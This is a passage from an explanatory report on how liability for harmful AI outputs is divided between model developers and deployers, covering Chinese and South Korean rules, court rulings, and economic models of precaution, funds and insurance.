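An app that directly calls a model already on file needs only a simpler registration with the regulator's local office. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the filing, and local offices had registered 105 apps and functions that used them. If the pharmacy called M directly, it could register the assistant based on M's filing. The firm that fine-tuned M would generally need its own filing, because the authorities had assessed a different model. This requirement is far stricter than the EU's one-third test and a more sensible way to check behaviour, but it is a heavy burden for a small firm.

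Registered apps must also display the name and filing number of the model they use. This is a simple way to show customers whose model gave an answer, which American and European customers often have trouble finding out. The number does not identify the checkpoint, so it would not replace the log.

### The Ultraman ruling

In February 2024, the Guangzhou Internet Court applied the measures to the operator of a website whose paid drawing tool used another company's model through an API. When users asked for Ultraman, a Japanese superhero, the tool drew pictures very similar to the original. The company that held the Chinese rights to the character sued the operator.

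The court treated the website as a provider of generative AI services, although it had not trained the model, and found that it had infringed copyright. It also found that the website had not taken reasonable care. The website gave rights holders no way to complain, did not warn users about other people's rights, and did not label the pictures as made by AI, all of which were under its control. The court awarded 10,000 yuan, about $1,400, and ordered the company to stop ordinary prompts from producing Ultraman, for instance by blocking keywords.

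The court refused to order the website to remove Ultraman from the training data, because the website had not trained the model. This was fair to the website but left the model unchanged, so other sites using it could keep generating images of Ultraman until the rights holder sued them or the supplier. This approach gives a Chinese claimant an easily identified defendant, though perhaps not the one that could fix the problem on every site.

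Copyright law is relatively favourable to claimants, and a customer who received bad advice might do worse. In a case reported in January 2026, the Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed a claim by a user whose chatbot had generated false details about a university, along with a promise to pay 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. The court held that the promise did not bind the company, and that a chatbot of this kind is a service and not a product, so the user had to prove fault. The painkiller customer would also have to prove fault in China, although a wrong dose is easier to foresee and much more dangerous than a wrong fact about a university.

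### South Korea: two kinds of AI business

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, divides AI businesses into those that develop and supply AI and those that use it to offer products or services. M's developer belongs to the first group and the pharmacy chain to the second. A developer with its own app belongs to both. The act treats someone who only uses a finished product as a user, even at work, so a film studio that makes a scene with an AI tool does not take on the duties of an AI business.

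A company that offers a generative AI product must tell users in advance that the product uses AI and must label the output. Developers of very powerful models, trained with at least 10²⁶ operations and meeting some further conditions, must assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life. Businesses that supply "high-impact" AI, in fields such as health care, hiring and lending, need a risk management plan, human oversight and records of what they did.

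Both kinds of business can have these high-impact duties. To avoid duplicate work, the rules let the second company rely on measures the developer has already taken, unless the second company significantly changes what the system does. That encourages a pharmacy to choose a developer with good documentation. It may also encourage the pharmacy to check less, even though M could pass the developer's safety tests and still give the wrong dose once the pharmacy connects it to a database of leaflets.

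The penalties are mild. Fines go up to 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing them. The ordinary civil courts still decide compensation.

### Duties in each channel

The table compares the three systems that attach duties to a model or service before anyone is hurt. California's column covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

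| Channel | California (SB 53) | China | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research release | No release report if outsiders mainly develop or evaluate the model; developer's risk framework still applies | Outside the measures if nobody offers the model to the public in China | No duties unless the supplier is running an AI business |
| Open weights | Developer publishes a report by the time of release; people who download the model owe nothing | Whoever offers a public service built on the weights; probably not a developer that only publishes them | Company that offers the product informs users and labels output; developer has safety duties if the model is powerful enough |
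| API | Developer publishes the same report; deployer owes nothing | Developer files the model; deployer registers its app and answers for the content | Deployer informs users and labels output; for high-impact uses, it can rely on the developer's measures if it changes little |
| Consumer app | Developer publishes the same report | Developer files the model and answers for the content | Developer has both sets of duties |

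## Which division of liability would prevent the most harm?

Governments disagree about which company should answer for a harmful output. Asking who was at fault often won't settle it, because M's developer and the pharmacy chain could each have done something about the painkiller dose. Economists ask the narrower question of which rule minimizes the sum of the harm and what people spend on preventing it. By that standard, a filter that costs €1 million and prevents €50,000 of injuries is not worth buying.

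### The cheapest precaution

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that the loss should fall on whoever could have avoided the accident most cheaply. Schäfer and Schönenberger (1998) explain the reasoning in an encyclopedia entry on liability rules. If everyone could bargain freely beforehand, they would pay whoever could take precautions most cheaply to do so, whatever the law said. Strangers can't bargain before an accident, so a court should put the loss on the party they would have paid.

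This is easy to apply when one company has an obvious fix. If the pharmacy's software fetched the leaflet for the wrong tablet, the pharmacy can correct the software in an afternoon, while M's developer may not know the leaflet exists.

But Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, points out that the idea of a cheapest avoider assumes either party could prevent the accident alone, when often each can only make it less likely. It may then be best for both to take some care, but a rule that makes only one of them liable gives the other no reason to. AI safeguards are usually like this, since refusal training and a filter each miss some of what the other catches.

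### A worked example

Suppose that one product built on M causes an expected harm (the size of the loss multiplied by its probability) of 10. All figures here are invented and in millions of euros a year. If only the developer takes care, it spends 2 and the harm falls to 4. If only the deployer takes care, it spends 1 and the harm falls to 6. If both take care, the harm falls to 1. Suppose also that each company does whatever costs it least.

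| Who is liable | Who takes care | Cost of care | Remaining harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Nobody | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Deployer only | Deployer | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Developer only | Developer | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Each for half | Both | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Each for half, but the deployer can pay only a tenth of its share | Developer | 2 | 4 | 6 |

The equal split prevents the most harm because each company saves more by being careful than it spends on care. If the deployer is careful, the developer's care cuts the harm from 6 to 1 and the developer's liability from 3 to 0.5, so it saves 2.5 by spending 2. If the developer is careful, the deployer's care cuts its liability from 2 to 0.5, so it saves 1.5 by spending 1.

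In the last row, the deployer has so little money that taking care would cut its bill only from 0.2 to 0.05. It therefore stops taking care. Joint and several liability would let victims collect their compensation from the developer, but it would not by itself make the deployer more careful.

An equal split does not always work so well. If the developer's care cost 3 instead of 2, the total cost would still be lowest, at 5, when both companies took care. But the developer would save only 2.5 by spending 3, so it would stop taking care, and the total would rise to 7. Schäfer and Schönenberger show that this is a general weakness of fixed shares. Each party saves only a fraction of the harm it prevents, so it has too little reason to prevent it.

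A negligence rule can solve this problem. Suppose a court makes a careless company pay the whole loss if the other company was careful. A careless developer would then owe 6, so it would rather spend 3 on care. The deployer would also take care, and the total cost would be 5. The victims would bear the remaining 1, because neither company was careless.

However, a court can apply that rule well only if it knows what care was reasonable and whether the company took it. Shavell's example is how often a driver checks the mirror, which is hard to observe. A court would have similar trouble finding out how thoroughly a developer searched its training data for wrong doses. Strict liability avoids this problem because a company that pays for all the harm has a reason to take every precaution worth its cost, including those a court would never see.

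Strict liability also affects how much of a risky activity companies undertake, as Shavell argued in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). Schäfer and Schönenberger describe an activity that is worth 100 to the company, needs precautions costing 80 and still causes harm of 30. Under negligence, a careful company goes ahead and gains 20, although society loses 10. Under strict liability, the company would have to pay for the harm and would lose 10 itself, so it would not start. Opening another channel is an activity of this kind, since a developer can take reasonable care in each channel and still open more channels than is good for society.

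The figures in the table also depend on every victim being able to prove where the harm came from. Suppose that the developer alone is liable but only one victim in five can trace the answer to M. The developer then expects to pay 2 if it does nothing and 0.8 if it takes care, so it would lose money by spending 2 on care. Schäfer and Schönenberger would multiply the damages in such cases, here by five. Better logs would also help, and more victims would then receive compensation, instead of a few receiving too much.

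### What contracts can repair

Companies that deal with each other can offset a bad liability rule by bargaining. If only the deployer is liable, it spends 1 on care and expects to pay 6 in damages. Care by the developer would cut those damages to 1, so the deployer would pay up to 5 for care that costs the developer 2. If the API fee rises by 3 to cover that care, both companies gain and the total cost falls from 7 to 4. If only the developer is liable, it can offer the deployer a discount of 2 to install a filter that costs the deployer 1 and saves the developer 3 in damages.

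*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) reaches a similar result for one model provider and several competing firms. If a regulator moves part of the firms' existing liability to the provider, the provider raises its fees to match, and safety spending and profits stay the same. Tsoy assumes that the provider bargains with each firm over both the fee and the firm's own safety work, and that every firm can pay.

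A large pharmacy chain might negotiate such a contract, with a lower fee if it passes an audit, but a small toymaker that signs up with a credit card gets standard terms. The developer can still pass on the average cost of liability by charging every customer more, but that does not reward customers who take care.

The developer and deployer of an open-weights model usually don't bargain with each other. The developer has no fee to raise or lower, and a licence requiring a filter would be hard to enforce. The total therefore stays at 7 if the law makes only the deployer liable, and at 6 if it makes only the developer liable. The choice of rule matters more here than it does for an API, where the parties can partly undo a bad rule through their contract.

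Contracts also work less well when one fix would protect many products. Suppose ten pharmacies build on M, each with the figures in the table, and correcting M costs 20, or 2 per pharmacy if they split it equally. If only the pharmacies are liable, the correction would save each of them 5, so none would pay for it alone, although together they would save 50. Each would also prefer that the others pay. If the developer were liable instead, it would save the full 50 and so have reason to pay for the correction.

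Tsoy finds the same difficulty in the formal model. The provider's safety work helps every firm, but bargaining gives the provider only part of the benefit, so it may invest too little. The firms would be willing to pay for more safety work as a group, but they can't because each negotiates its fee separately. Tsoy suggests that a subsidy to the provider, funded partly by a tax on the firms that benefit, might help.

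### When a safety rule backfires

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, find that a rule aimed only at deployers can make products less safe. In their mathematical model, a developer and a specialist that adapts the developer's AI model first agree how to share the revenue. The developer then supplies some level of safety, and the specialist can add more. In the simplest version, revenue rises in proportion to the final level of safety, and each company's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds.

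If *d* is the safety that the developer supplies, *s* is the final level and the companies share revenue equally, the profits are:

- Developer: *s*/2 − *d*²
- Specialist: *s*/2 − (*s* − *d*)²

Without regulation, each company adds 0.25, and the product reaches 0.5. A regulator can set a minimum for the developer's model, for the finished product or for both. The table shows the results for an equal split of revenue, using minimums from the paper's examples.

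| Minimum level of safety | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 for the product | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 for the developer's model | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| 0.5 for the model and 1 for the product | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

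In the second row, the developer knows that the specialist must reach 0.49 anyway, so it stops contributing. The specialist does all the work and keeps almost none of the profit. The fall in safety is small here, but by the same formulas a minimum of 0.38 would cut safety from 0.50 to 0.38. A minimum below 0.375 would change nothing, and one somewhat above 0.5 would raise safety. A rule can therefore reduce safety if it requires no more than the companies would have provided without it. Laufer and colleagues prove that some minimum reduces safety however the companies divide the revenue, as long as each gets a share.

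When the law sets minimums for both companies, they earn more than they did without regulation, because each can rely on the other to do more. Without the law, each would have liked this but could not rely on the other's promise.

Tsoy does not find the backfiring effect, and attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' cost formula and their simpler treatment of competition and bargaining. The order of investment and bargaining probably matters most. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the companies fix their revenue shares before anyone invests, so a developer gets nothing for reducing the specialist's work. In Tsoy's model, the provider invests first and negotiates its fee afterwards, so it can charge for the work it has saved the firms. Frequently revised API prices seem closer to Tsoy's model, and long revenue-sharing deals seem closer to Laufer and colleagues'.

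In Tsoy's main model, the firms bear the cost of accidents, and the accident rate falls steadily as companies add safety data. The firms spend less on safety when the provider spends more, but never by enough to lower overall safety. If the firms use open weights that nobody has made safer for them, overall safety investment is generally lower. Tsoy assumes that firms are similar and enforcement is perfect, and excludes catastrophes. A very strict standard could make firms stop using the model or drive the provider out of the market.

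These models therefore give good reason to put duties on both companies, but they can't show how large each company's share of damages should be. Laufer and colleagues study minimum standards that a regulator enforces perfectly, not lawsuits that an injured customer might lose.

A third study, *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025), is less directly relevant because it measures consumer surplus, the value buyers get beyond the price they pay, rather than harm. In its model, one provider sells fine-tuning and use of its AI model to two competing firms. Policies that promote price competition help consumers only when computing or preparing data is expensive, because lower prices also reduce what the firms gain from fine-tuning. Subsidies for computing help consumers only when those costs are low. Policies that promote competition on quality always help consumers,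 although they cut the firms' profits and raise the provider's.

These results don't rank liability rules, because the model leaves out injuries, and a product can be good value for its buyer but dangerous to somebody else. They do show why a rule that cuts a deployer's profits could also reduce what it spends on its product. Tsoy finds a similar tension when a regulator adds new liability instead of moving existing liability. The companies have more reason to take care, but less to gain from the business as a whole. The first effect outweighs the second if safety work can prevent most of the harm.

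Liability can also change whether people use a model at all. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026) examines a doctor who is liable if an AI tool leads to the wrong treatment. The tool works less well for disadvantaged patients. As liability rises, the doctor can go from overusing the tool to underusing it, and then back to overusing it, because liability also affects how the AI company designs the tool. At intermediate levels of liability, the patients the law was meant to protect lose access to the tool. A pharmacist who was personally liable for every answer from M might react the same way.

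### Making responsibility follow control

Many proposals start from the principle that responsibility should follow control, as Buytaert puts it. *Delegation Rights* (2026), a study of AI agents that act on people's accounts, would place responsibility on whoever is best able to prevent, monitor or control the risk. The agent's provider would be responsible if the agent exceeded its permission or the provider failed to keep logs. The platform would be responsible for careless basic security, and the account holder for fraudulent instructions.

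Holding companies liable for the safeguards they control usually puts liability on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost, because the company that controls a safeguard can often improve it most cheaply. Courts can also use records to establish control, since they may be able to tell from a contract or a log who wrote the system prompt.

Critics of open release raise the best objection, which is that companies choose how much control to keep. Courts could treat the decision to give up control as an exercise of control, but they would still have to divide the loss when both companies had control, as in the worked example. *Delegation Rights* does not derive a single liability rule from its model either.

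### Strict liability for developers

Other proposals would make the developer pay for harm without proof that it was careless. A fix by the developer can protect every product that uses the model, the developer usually has more money than its customers, and outsiders can't easily judge how carefully it trained the model. The developer would also have less reason to avoid learning about faults, because it would owe the money whether or not it knew of them. If it could bargain with its API customers, it could pay them to take precautions too.

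Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, names two legal scholars who favour strict liability. Renee Henson defends it for catastrophic harms caused by AI, and Gabriel Weil combines it with punitive damages. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence, partly because it better accounts for benefits that go to people other than the developer.

Suppose that publishing M's weights would earn the developer 10 in new business, give other people free benefits worth 50, and cause harm of 20 even if the developer were careful. Under strict liability the developer would lose 10, so it would not publish, and society would miss a net gain of 40. Under negligence it would publish, because a careful developer would not be liable for the harm. This is the best objection to strict liability for open weights. It is weaker for an API, because the developer can charge customers for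 more of the benefit.

The objection is also weaker when the harm comes from a mistake the developer could have corrected. A mistake such as a doubled dose benefits nobody, and the developer could fix it and still publish the model. The hard cases are those where an ability that helps most users also helps a few do harm.

### Negligence for the most advanced models

Ramakrishnan thinks negligence should be the main basis of liability for foundation models, which are general models that companies adapt for many uses. Negligence is flexible enough to cover a model that works as a chatbot in one product and as an independent agent in another.

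Product liability fits less well. Besides the gap for models used only inside a company, Ramakrishnan finds gaps when a developer publishes a model openly or gives private access to it. Product liability also focuses on consumers' interests and separates products from procedures, though a procedure such as a developer's account monitoring may do as much for safety as the model's training. Ramakrishnan also finds gaps and distortions in vicarious liability, which makes employers pay for their employees' wrongs, partly because a court would again have to decide when software's behavior counts as careless.

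Ramakrishnan would change negligence law in two ways:

- Developers would owe a duty of care for some financial and emotional harm, if a model behaved much as a person does in committing a serious wrong.
- A claimant could get the case to a jury without further proof of carelessness, if a model behaved like someone committing a crime or an intentional wrong, or clearly failed to perform as safely as people may legitimately expect.

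The second change would help the painkiller customer, who could point to the doubled dose without having to find the mistake in M's training. It also partly answers the best objection to negligence, which is that courts can't see most of what a developer does and don't know how much care is reasonable. But the more often juries infer carelessness from the output alone, the closer the rule comes to strict liability. The change also leaves Shavell's other problem unsolved, because a careful developer still pays nothing for the harm that remains and may release too much.

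Ramakrishnan also worries that the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, a concern similar to VandeHei and Allen's about public warnings. Ramakrishnan therefore wants regulation as well, with public bodies or neutral experts checking that developers look for and reduce risks.

### A common fund

Sometimes nobody can tell how much each party contributed to a harm, as when either refusal training or a filter would have stopped the answer. For these cases, Hilbert suggests three older schemes as models. Under Superfund, the American law on cleaning up polluted sites, each company that contributed is liable for its share unless it shows otherwise. A tax on every vaccine dose pays for a fund that covers certain injuries unless the evidence shows that the vaccine did not cause them. Nuclear operators must all contribute to a common insurance pool.

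About 60 per cent of the vaccine fund's awards come through settlements in which the government does not find that the vaccine caused the injury. A similar AI fund could pay the painkiller customer without a long argument over the system prompt.

A fund may pay victims well but prevent very little harm. If hundreds of companies pay the same levy, adding a filter hardly changes a company's own bill. If such a fund replaced liability in the worked example, neither company would take care, and the total cost would be 10 again. The fund could charge companies with bad records more, or reclaim money from those at fault, but it would then need much of the evidence about fault that a fund is meant to make unnecessary.

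The Superfund approach gives companies more reason to behave well, because a company with complete logs has a better chance of proving that its share was small. It could be harsh on a developer that published open weights, because the developer would have no such logs. Hilbert proposes adding pooled schemes to fault-based liability, and a flat levy does less damage in that role.

### Compulsory insurance

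A deployer that can't pay damages has little reason to prevent harm, and compulsory insurance directly addresses this problem. *Delegation Rights* suggests that providers of high-risk agents might have to carry insurance or post a bond, a sum set aside to cover claims, before they are certified.

In the worked example, an insurer that covers the poor deployer's half share expects to pay 2 if the deployer has no filter and 0.5 if it has one. If the premium reflects this, the deployer saves 1.5 on its premium by spending 1 on the filter, and the total cost falls from 6 to 4. But if the insurer can't tell who has a filter and charges everyone the same, the deployer has no reason to buy one. Victims still receive their money, but the total cost stays at 6.

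*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats strict liability and compulsory insurance as two ways to make deployers bear the cost of rare, severe harm. Deployers that bear only part of that cost check their systems too little. Their checks also produce tools and knowledge that help others, but they receive little in return. Liability insurance pays only what the insured company legally owes, so compulsory insurance can work only after the law decides who is liable.

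The most serious objection is that insurers may not be able to price the risk. They usually rely on years of past claims, but a model can change overnight and keep its name. House fires mostly happen one at a time, while a single fault in M could lead to claims against all its deployers in the same week. A shared pool like the nuclear operators' could spread that loss, and insurers could require logs and tests before offering cover. These measures would still miss people who anonymously post fine-tuned copies of M, because no authority can check whether they are insured.
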